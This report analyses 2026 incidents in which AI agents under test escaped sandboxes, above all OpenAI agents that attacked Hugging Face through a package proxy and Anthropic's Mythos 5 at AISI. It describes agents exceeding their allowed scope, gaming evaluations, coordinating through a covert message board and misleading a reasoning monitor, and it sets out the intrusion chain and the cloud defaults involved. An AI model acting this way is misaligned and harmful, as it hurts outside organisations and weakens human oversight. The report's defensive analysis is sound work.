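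Every AISI run had internet access, so access doesn't explain why the agents behaved so differently. Most agents used it without doing anything AISI objected to. If each run used a single model, the published figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

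Anthropic's first explanation also relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which seemed reasonable because the prompt ruled out internet access. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had trusted such statements too much, and that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly recognised this about 1% of the time.

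The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the agent was about to commit to publishing its package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the agent acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. When they told it unambiguously that the connection led to the public internet, it did not publish the package by that route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

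Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays containing hints that the attack was unauthorised. The research model stopped on its own during the incident but continued in most replays, so Anthropic thinks its restraint may have been luck.

These experiments are good evidence against a purely technical explanation, although the replays couldn't reproduce the original environment perfectly. Anthropic was also investigating its own models, but its revised conclusion is more credible because it is less flattering than its first one. It has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

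The testers also influenced the models' conduct. Anthropic's prompts contained a false statement about the network and set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the agents' conduct, because they also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic had also removed some training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, and now believes this probably made Mythos 5 behave worse.

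Better prompts would help, but they don't replace a closed network. Anthropic now advises testers to tell an agent not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. When its researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the agent stopped immediately in 90% of replays. If it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can fail for a similar reason. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's claims about a simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Such claims don't affect a firewall, and at both AISI and Alibaba the first warning came from network traffic.

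For Irregular's tests, then, the configuration better shows how to prevent such incidents, while the models' conduct explains much of the extent of the damage. Conduct probably matters more in ROME's case, because nobody had given that agent a hacking task. It also matters more wherever testers want the network open. Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular maintains models need internet access for a full test of their cybersecurity skills. Testers who accept that argument can still limit the agent to the sites it needs, but they also need a monitor that can stop a run before the agent misuses one of those sites.

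## Which permissions did agents use in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They exploited previously unknown software flaws at both companies to get in, then mostly used access that Hugging Face's systems already granted. Some of this access came from Kubernetes and AWS defaults, but Hugging Face had created the most powerful permission by mistake.

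### What happened

To measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, OpenAI ran them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, and turned off the filters that normally block such work. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The test's difficulty probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

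The agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its models' involvement on July 21. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27.

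About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they coordinated through an improvised message board. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how they did so. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist wrote it after six days of work at OpenAI.

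Delinea, a company that sells access-control products, analyzed Hugging Face's timeline in *Every credential was a read* (2026). It counted roughly 17,600 recovered actions, of which only 271 belonged to the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. The agents could tolerate thousands of failed attempts, which is why Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

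OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the count of five covers only customer content, and that the agents also got into an internal database and several clusters. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and verified that its published packages were clean.

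The accounts differ on how much control the agents gained. Delinea says they had full administrative rights on two clusters within a second and reached most of the others with the same setup. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another.

### How OpenAI's package proxy let the agents out

OpenAI's test containers had no direct internet connection. They installed software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own network.

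Many research workloads shared one credential for this proxy. OpenAI had designed it that way, and each new test received the credential without anyone choosing it for that test, so it is best classified as an inherited setting. The credential let agents in unrelated runs leave files for one another. In May, an agent left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes, added their own and began exchanging information, which required no software flaw. OpenAI could have kept the runs apart by giving each its own credential and storage.

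In late June, a flaw in the proxy also let agents use the shared credential to gain administrator rights. OpenAI's responders found the activity through a security alert on June 27, but advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' heavy use made the proxy unavailable. OpenAI then rebuilt it, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

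The shared credential therefore doesn't seem to have contributed directly to the Hugging Face intrusion. By July 8, agents had made a new message board out of folder names in the rebuilt proxy, and OpenAI doesn't explain which permission let them create the folders. The old credential may still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was in use.

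The agents got onto the internet through another unknown flaw in Artifactory. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. These are software flaws, and only JFrog could fix them properly.

A flaw in the proxy only partly explains the agents' internet access. The flaw let the agents control where the proxy sent requests. OpenAI evidently hadn't limited the proxy's outgoing traffic to package registries, because the requests could also reach sites unrelated to packages, such as a bug tracker and a screenshot service. OpenAI had restricted the test environment much more tightly. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet even though the agent had root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox.

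OpenAI doesn't say who, if anyone, chose the looser setting for the proxy. It could have been a default, a deliberate choice or an oversight. In each case, the remedy is a firewall outside the proxy that lets it reach only the registries it needs.

The agents also used credentials and an application that other people had left exposed. They found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. The agents also took over a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had published without a login. These were local mistakes by the users and the application's owner. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions would have limited what the agents could do with the exposed accounts,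 and requiring a login would have made the application much harder to exploit.

Agents also compromised OpenAI's systems, although this didn't contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 19, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get root access to one of the company's cluster machines. OpenAI could have patched this flaw, unlike the unknown ones in Artifactory. Agents also gained administrator rights over the cluster and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys.

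### What Hugging Face's systems allowed

Hugging Face processes datasets that users upload on workers that run in Kubernetes pods. Two flaws in the processing code let the agents read files and run their own code on a worker. Hugging Face has since fixed both. The table lists the other access the agents used, grouped by source.

| Access | Effect | Source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service-account token in the worker's pod | Contacting the cluster's API server | Shipped default | Turn off the automatic token |
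| No admission policy against privileged pods | Root access to nodes | Shipped default | Enforce at least the Baseline level |
| A node's right to request service-account tokens | Acting as the storage driver | Shipped default | Keep node credentials away from pods |
| The machine's cloud role, available to pods | Acting as the node | Probably a shipped default | Block pods from the metadata service |
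| A storage driver's right to create pods in any namespace | Root access to nodes | Template or local mistake | Limit the right to one namespace |
| Passwords and cloud keys in the worker's environment | Reading an internal database | Local mistake | Give each workload a short-lived identity |
| One Secret holding 136 keys | Access to many systems from a single read | Local mistake | Store keys separately, by purpose |
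| A connector with full rights on every cluster it served | Administrator access to other clusters | Local mistake | Give each cluster its own narrow credential |
| A reusable key for the company's private network | 181 device enrolments | Local mistake | Issue keys that work once and expire quickly |

The Kubernetes documentation confirms the first two defaults. Hugging Face called the missing admission policy a weakness and has since added stricter controls.

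The token default would not have allowed much harm without a local change to permissions. According to OpenAI, an agent used a worker's service-account token to read the connector's credential. Kubernetes doesn't let ordinary service accounts read Secrets by default, so someone must have granted that permission.

Nodes can request service-account tokens because the kubelet has to renew the tokens of the pods it runs. Removing that right would break the cluster. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default limited which services a node can request tokens for. In trackr.live's view, this wouldn't have stopped the agents, because the limit doesn't restrict which account the token belongs to, and nearly every pod already has a token for the API server. Keeping the node's own credentials away from pods is more useful, since an agent then can't easily pose as the node.

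#### Is access to machine credentials a default?

In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale calls pods' access to machine credentials "the default that remains when no decision is made". AWS's documentation partly supports this, since AWS often sets a hop limit that lets containers reach the credentials. The access therefore most likely came from a shipped default, but administrators can also choose that limit themselves, and add-ons sometimes need it.

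After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked all pods from reaching the metadata service. Lowering the hop limit blocks most of this access, but trackr.live notes that some storage drivers need the metadata service for certain functions. Administrators should check what their add-ons depend on and try the change on a test cluster first.

#### Who gave the storage driver its permissions?

According to trackr.live, whose analysis AI models drafted and a person reviewed, the storage driver's excessive role cost Hugging Face more than any other.

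It isn't clear who wrote the role. Hugging Face may have written it, which would make it a local mistake, but if it was a template that came with a vendor's driver, other customers may have the same problem.

One possible explanation is the design of Hugging Face's open-source *hf-csi-driver*, which starts a separate pod for each storage connection. A driver of this kind needs some permission to create pods, but it may only need to create them in its own namespace. There is also no evidence that this was the driver involved.

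A storage driver could still do harm with a narrower role. *Best Practices* for the Secrets Store CSI Driver, a different driver, tells administrators to treat it as privileged because it can mount folders from the node and view pods' tokens. Such a driver runs on every node, so it is hard to keep away from untrusted pods. Its permissions therefore need as much attention as those of the pods that run untrusted code.

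#### The connector and the keys

Hugging Face used an internal connector, or broker, to manage access to its clusters. It gave the connector one credential for all of them and put it in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted control. Delinea quotes the company as admitting that "we had wrongly provisioned that broker". Kubernetes provides the group but doesn't place new accounts in it, so this was a local mistake rather than a default.

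The connector's credential was in a Secret with 135 other keys, including one for the company's private network. An account that can read a Secret gets everything in it. Dividing the keys among several Secrets would have helped only if Hugging Face had also limited who could read each one.

The broad credentials also added to the recovery work. Hugging Face rotated all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents hadn't accessed, and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. With separate credentials for each cluster, it might have been able to show that some clusters were safe and leave them alone.

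With a stolen signing key, the agents could issue valid identity tokens themselves. Hugging Face had stored the key in a Kubernetes Secret. trackr.live recommends keeping such keys in a key-management service that never releases them, with a separate program that checks what each new token would allow. The check is necessary because a compromised workload could otherwise use the service to sign anything.

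The sources disagree about the harm from this key. Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's July timeline, says the agents used the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI's August report says an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI's report is probably more complete, because OpenAI could examine the agents' runs.

### What held

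Some of Hugging Face's permissions were narrow enough to stop the agents. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a node's credentials but could read only that node and its pod. Kubernetes refused the agent's attempts to list other objects or read Secrets. Access to the metadata service wasn't enough to give an agent control of a cluster, and the agents also needed the other permissions that Hugging Face had left too broad.

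The node's cloud role was also limited. According to Delinea, AWS refused every change the agents tried to make with it. The agents had marked the destructive requests as dry runs, which test a permission without changing anything, so they might not have deleted anything even if the role had allowed it. Hugging Face's controls also denied 84 operations on its stores of credentials and cluster keys.

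The agents never reached the main production database. It accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, so a stolen password wouldn't have been enough. The smaller database they did read relied on a permanent password from the worker's environment.

The build system blocked only some of the agents' actions. The agents had permission to change some private repositories, and they opened a draft pull request in one. Hugging Face's policies on what build jobs may run blocked harmful edits to the build scripts, according to trackr.live. No altered code reached a release or production. But OpenAI reports that the pull request started a CI job, which ran code that contacted an outside address. Requiring a person's approval before such a job starts would probably have prevented this too.

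None of these controls depended on a person responding in time. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs but failed to raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. Delinea has an interest in this comparison because it sells access controls, but the evidence comes from Hugging Face's account of its own failures.

### Which setting would have shortened the chain most?

Limiting outgoing traffic from OpenAI's package proxy would probably have made the biggest difference. The agents relied on the proxy to reach the internet, and without that access Hugging Face's weak settings wouldn't have mattered. The agents could still have taken over the proxy, but they could have reached far fewer destinations from it.

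An allowlist of package registries might not have been enough. Some registries accept uploads, and the agents had exposed credentials for an account on an outside storage service that could have been on such a list. A proxy that served only packages OpenAI had already downloaded would have been safer but less convenient, because someone would have had to add each new package in advance. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment.

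Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's proxy, so it needs a different fix. Delinea considers blocking pods from the metadata service the best single change. Among changes to the defaults, this is a good choice because it has few drawbacks where add-ons don't need the service, and it would have made it much harder for an agent on a worker to act as the node and then as the storage driver.

It might not have stopped the agents from gaining control of other clusters, however, because they would still have had the secrets in the worker's environment and the token in its pod. If OpenAI is right that a worker's token could read the connector's credential, the agents could have reached the other clusters without the node's credentials. Narrowing the connector's rights would have helped whichever route they took.

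Had there been an admission policy, it would have rejected new privileged pods, including those the storage driver had permission to create. But it wouldn't have affected privileged workloads that were already running, and OpenAI also describes an agent getting root access through one of those.

The connector was probably the most damaging single setting at Hugging Face, and no vendor default caused it. Safer defaults in Kubernetes and AWS would have removed several of the agents' options, but they would not have corrected the connector mistake.

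Tighter defaults alone would not have prevented every part of the attack at either company. Nobody could have patched the flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's dataset code before someone discovered them. Even with every setting in the table corrected, an attacker could still have run code on a Hugging Face worker and read the data that worker needed for its job.

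## How often do models use access they were not meant to have?

Published rates range from about one run in 23,500 to more than nine in ten agents. They differ because developers counted different things under different conditions, and none measures ordinary coding work.

### Access, ability and inclination

Suppose the test-repair agent's machine has a colleague's cloud key in an old configuration file. The agent can misuse the key only if the key is there, if the agent is able to find and use it, and if it does so without being asked. The chance of misuse in a run is the product of three probabilities:

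$$P(\text{misuse}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{able})$$

An operator can bring the first probability close to zero by deleting the key. The second rises as models become more skilful. The third is the hardest to measure and depends on the model's training, its instructions and the task.

Security benchmarks mostly measure what models can do when instructed. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) told models to break out of containers and found that they exploited common configuration mistakes most reliably. A model that escapes when told to may never try it unasked. But models have also exploited such mistakes on their own since at least 2024, when OpenAI's o1 used a misconfigured container service to read protected files during a security test.

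### What the rates count

| Runs counted | Behaviour | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in which the agent could have reached the internet | Breaking into an outside organisation's systems | 6 of 141,006 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's July test | Joining the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 of tens of thousands | Redwood Research |
| Agents in that test that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack | Joining the attack on Hugging Face | Over 90% of 533 | Redwood Research |
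| A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident | Taking a severely harmful action | About 80% for Mythos 5; about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |

The lowest rate is a minimum estimate, because Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion and the count leaves out agents that overstepped without breaking into anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs where AISI had deliberately opened the network.

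Mythos 5's rate of about 80% comes from a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to real systems.

The OpenAI figures come from the independent review by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. A larger total would make both shares smaller. But nearly all the agents that became established on the board joined the attack, so the rate can be very high in particular circumstances even when it is low overall.

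Besides the board, the same part of the package proxy held 18.8 million other entries, and the reviewers estimated that over 90% of them related to attempts to cheat. Agents that never used the board may have made some of those attempts, so counting the board's users probably understates how many agents broke the rules.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show how likely each model was to attack, because OpenAI hasn't published how many agents it launched on each model.

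The review has other limits. The reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and expect they missed others. They had no access to the research model and didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the conclusions about motives.

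### Impossible tasks

The 198 test tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which is well above 22%. The estimate may be too high, or models may have found answers to some of those tasks in unintended ways. OpenAI also didn't assign impossible tasks at random, so the figures can't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of working for a long time without success.

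However, the agents' written reasoning supports a link. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reviewers found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. No agent tried to alert a person, and only a handful considered it.

The reviewers also analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring system, and 66 also had a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. An agent with this broader interest might collect a key it came across even if it had no immediate use for it. The reviewers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

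In the January intrusion, which Anthropic reported in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times later in the run. In between, it explored the network and reached an outside organisation's machine, where it found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. The intrusion might not have happened if the model had been able to end the task.

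Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. The test-repair agent may face a test that can't pass because another team's server is down. The agent should report that, but if it treats a passing test as the only acceptable result, it has a reason to look for access it wasn't meant to have.

### Effort and training

OpenAI varied how much reasoning its agents could do on a task, in some cases allowing far more than its products do. The longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board.

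This doesn't show that effort makes a model less careful, because an agent that runs longer also has more chances to find an opening and is more likely to still be running when other agents leave messages. The practical effect for an operator is the same either way. Limiting running time reduces these opportunities, but it also stops some agents that would have finished the task properly.

Training can make the behaviour more common. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to its research model and found that agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks.

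In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had root privileges, and used them to change the time. Training rewarded the model in cases like this, which made similar behaviour more likely. The task didn't need root access, so running the browser under an ordinary account would have blocked this method.

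OpenAI measured the increase over only part of one training run, which helped produce the model behind most of the July intrusion. Other models may not follow the same pattern. OpenAI measured the increase by searching the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always include everything that influenced an action. Anthropic looked for a different problem, biased reasoning, in its own runs and found that it didn't become more common during training.

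An overall rate can also hide a rise in serious cases. In OpenAI's figures on unauthorised messages between agents, the overall rate stayed fairly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

### System prompts and explicit limits

After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, using the system prompt and harness from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

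This is encouraging, but OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall this far, so other conditions may produce a smaller reduction. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to Codex, the company's coding agent, in another.

A hundredfold reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 5% of agents overstepped under the test prompt, fewer than 0.05% would do so under the production prompt. In a batch of 20,000 agents, nearly ten could still overstep.

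Anthropic tested more specific changes by replaying the moment when Claude Opus 4.7 discovered a real company's website.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

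Replays in which the model only read public pages or user data made up most of the 69% and nearly all of the 23%. The model responded much more strongly to evidence that it lacked permission than to evidence that the company was real. It questioned ownership or authorisation on its own in only 1.5% of replays.

The result covers one model at one point in one task, but it is still a good reason to tell an agent explicitly which systems it may use. However, OpenAI had told the agents in its test to use only the intended flaw and warned them that other methods would fail, and many still looked for ways around the rule. PocketOS's written safety rules didn't protect its database either. Instructions can make an agent less likely to use a stray key, but the only way to rule that out is to remove the key.

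### Credentials that models come across

Developers also report this behaviour in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that earlier versions had searched for credentials using low-level information about running programs, and had tried to get around sandboxes and increase their own permissions. In several cases, they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

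Anthropic reported a number of these credential searches but gave no rate. The card does give a rate for covering up wrongdoing. Clear examples appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic found none from the final version. That rate can't be applied to credential searches, because an agent can use a key without trying to hide it.

Other cards from 2026 describe the tendency more generally. Claude Opus 4.6 showed more "overly agentic behavior" when operating a computer, though not enough to change Anthropic's assessment of whether to release it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Studies of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive (Anthropic). If so, telling a model that such actions are wrong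 may not be enough to prevent them.

Agents don't use every credential they find. During OpenAI's July test, one agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had compromised. It considered emailing a researcher to request private data and asked the other agents for consent. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent didn't send the email. However, the reviewers found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did, and these agents were already using a system they had no right to use.

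### Were these tests too unusual to matter?

Most of these rates come from tests that made misuse more likely. The developers told models to attack something, turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some cases gave the models tasks they couldn't complete. Anthropic believes its models are unlikely to behave this way when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. OpenAI reports that its review system, which checks actions that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

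These are good reasons not to apply the highest rates to ordinary agents. A coding agent with a production system prompt, a task that can be completed and a second model checking its actions is probably much less likely to use access it was not meant to have.

But some of the evidence comes from tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to get access by attacking the package proxy, and failed. Five days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and searched for it using a Hugging Face user's exposed token. The agent that used its browser's root privileges was also doing an ordinary task.

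The PocketOS deletion happened in a commercial product during routine work, which shows that such misuse can happen outside a test. One case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

The objection is also weaker where it relies on a model's belief that it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar, though less pronounced, in models from other developers. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

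Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". In its August 2026 risk report, it attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the recent incidents.

Safeguards designed to catch hacking may also miss the simplest kind of misuse. If the test-repair agent finds a valid cloud key and uses it to restart a database, the request may look like routine administration. To catch this, a filter would need information showing that nobody had given the agent that key for this task.

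Even a low rate can lead to frequent incidents when a company runs many agents. If one run in 23,500 caused an incident in ordinary use, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have one about every three and a half weeks. The real rate could be much lower or higher, and would depend on how many usable credentials the company left within the agents' reach.

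## How common are permissive defaults, and what happens when vendors tighten them?

Surveys find permissive settings at rates ranging from a tenth of clusters on Amazon's Kubernetes service to nearly all organisations that use Azure's AI services. Vendors have tightened several defaults in recent years, but usually only for new resources, so many of the older settings are still in use.

### Cloud accounts and clusters

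The largest measurements come from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security tools and examines the cloud accounts of thousands of its customers. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November, shows that people rarely change a convenient default. Azure generates long-lived access keys whenever someone creates a resource in its AI service, and 97% of Azure organisations leave this behaviour on. By comparison, only 17% of organisations that use Amazon's Bedrock use its long-lived keys.

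These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Datadog counted keys that exist on Azure but only keys in use on AWS. Unused keys still matter, because an agent with a developer's access could use them.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers more of the settings described in earlier sections, using data from September 2024.

| Setting | How common | Vendor's default? |
|---|---|---|
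| AWS machines that don't require version 2 of the metadata service | 68% | On many launch routes |
| EKS clusters with an API server open to the internet | Almost half | Yes |
| Google Cloud machines whose default account can edit the project or read all its stored files | 33% | Yes |
| EKS clusters without audit logs | Over 25% | Yes |
| AWS machines with an overly broad role | Over 18% | No |
| EKS clusters whose nodes have a dangerously broad role | 10% | No |

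In this list, the permissive settings vendors supply are more common than those customers have to create. Google's Kubernetes service is an exception. Datadog found that 6% of the service's clusters used an overly powerful default account, while 9% used an overly powerful account the customer had set up.

A pod can often obtain its node's role. In those 10% of clusters, that role could give the test-repair agent full administrator access, a way to gain it, access to every stored file in the account, or control of other workloads.

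Datadog's customers pay for monitoring, so they are probably more careful about security than most organisations, and the rates elsewhere may be higher. Datadog also sells tools that find these problems, and its researchers decide which roles count as too broad. Its Kubernetes figures don't cover network policies or Pod Security levels, so they don't show how many clusters keep the defaults for either.

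### Build pipelines

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) checked 382 workflow files from active open-source projects in Java, Python and C++ and found that 71.2% set no permissions for the job token.

The 71.2% figure shows how much depends on the repository's default. It isn't the share of workflows that can write to their repositories, since a newer repository's default may be read-only.

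Abrokwah and Ghaleb also found that 96.3% of the workflows set no time limit, so GitHub's six-hour default applies. If the test-repair agent can't fix the test, it could spend up to six hours looking for other ways to make it pass. The workflow's author can set a shorter limit in one line.

Stating the token's permissions solves only part of the problem, because every step in a job shares them. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 500 workflows from GitHub's most popular repositories and found that 46.3% of their 12,915 jobs were overprivileged. In one example, the last step of a job needs write access to comment on pull requests. A third-party tool in the same job only lists changed files, but it gets the same access and could use it to approve a pull request.

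An agent that runs as one step in a longer job is in the same position as that tool. Moazen and colleagues built a system that gives each step only the permissions it needs. In 42 overprivileged jobs, the system removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. It works only on runners that a team operates itself. On GitHub's own runners, a team can put the agent in a separate job, but passing files between jobs takes extra work.

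Both studies looked at public projects, and Moazen and colleagues chose especially popular ones. Private company repositories could be better or worse.

### Tests of two agent platforms

There is less evidence about platforms built specifically for agents. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their IBM Research team ran on proprietary products in 2025. Two products are too few to estimate how common a weakness is, but the tests show what professional development teams left unsecured.

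One product was an assistant that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. The testers hid instructions in a bug report and got the assistant to run their code on its hosting platform. The assistant's container could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the service.

The other product let customers build their own agents and ran their Python code in a Kubernetes container. The container had unrestricted outgoing network access and little system-call filtering, and it contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files persisted across container instances, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

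The open network and weak filtering resemble Kubernetes' defaults, but the paper contains nothing on whether they came from Kubernetes. The second platform's developers deliberately set few restrictions because they saw it as a place to experiment and expected customers to add safeguards before production. AWS made a similar assumption about the roles its AgentCore toolkit generates.

The developers also trusted their cloud infrastructure because it had already hosted other applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the testers' activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Monitoring designed to catch outside intruders can miss an agent for the same reason.

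Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that the altered Cline release installed. As of February 2026, it could run tools in a sandbox, but its main session ran outside one by default, typically with all the user's permissions. They warned that OpenClaw's many overlapping permission lists were hard to understand, so a user trying to tighten them could easily make a mistake.

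### How Amazon changed its metadata service

Amazon's move to version 2 of the metadata service is the best-documented change to a permissive default. Amazon introduced version 2 in November 2019 but left it to customers to require it. Datadog Security Labs reported that as many as 93% of AWS machines still didn't require it in September 2022.

Amazon then changed the default for one way of launching EC2 instances at a time (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default*, 2023; AWS, 2024).

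| Date | What changed | What the change left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Machines using the new Amazon Linux image require version 2 | Machines using other images |
| November 2023 | Quick Start launches in the web console require it | Other ways of starting a machine |
| March 2024 | Customers can make it the default for new machines in an account | Accounts and regions where nobody turns this on |
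| Mid-2024 | Newly released machine types require it by default | Older machine types |

According to Datadog Security Labs, 21% of machines required version 2 in 2023 and 32% did in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that about half did in 2025, six years after Amazon introduced the safer version.

Older machines account for much of the delay. In September 2024, 42% of machines started in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Most of the new machines still accepted version 1. According to AWS's current documentation, a machine will accept version 1 unless the launch request, the account or the image specifies otherwise.

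Requiring version 2 breaks software that supports only version 1. Gibbs, an engineer who blogs about the change, says the list of likely failures is short and puts outdated AWS software libraries first.

Datadog's 2024 data also suggests that compatibility was often not the obstacle. Over two weeks, 70% of machines used only version 2 but just 32% required it, so at least 38% of all machines could probably have refused version 1 without any effect. Two weeks might miss a job that runs once a month, so a cautious team would watch for longer, using the count of version 1 requests that AWS provides.

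The average organisation required version 2 on 47% of its machines, but the rate across all machines was only 32%. This suggests that organisations with more machines were slower to adopt the requirement.

It's hard to say how much of the increase came from the new defaults. Datadog credits them but also thinks more organisations had become aware of the problem. Organisations sometimes adopt safer settings without a new default. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of organisations whose GitHub jobs log in to AWS using only short-lived credentials rose from 37% to 54%, although teams have to set this up themselves.

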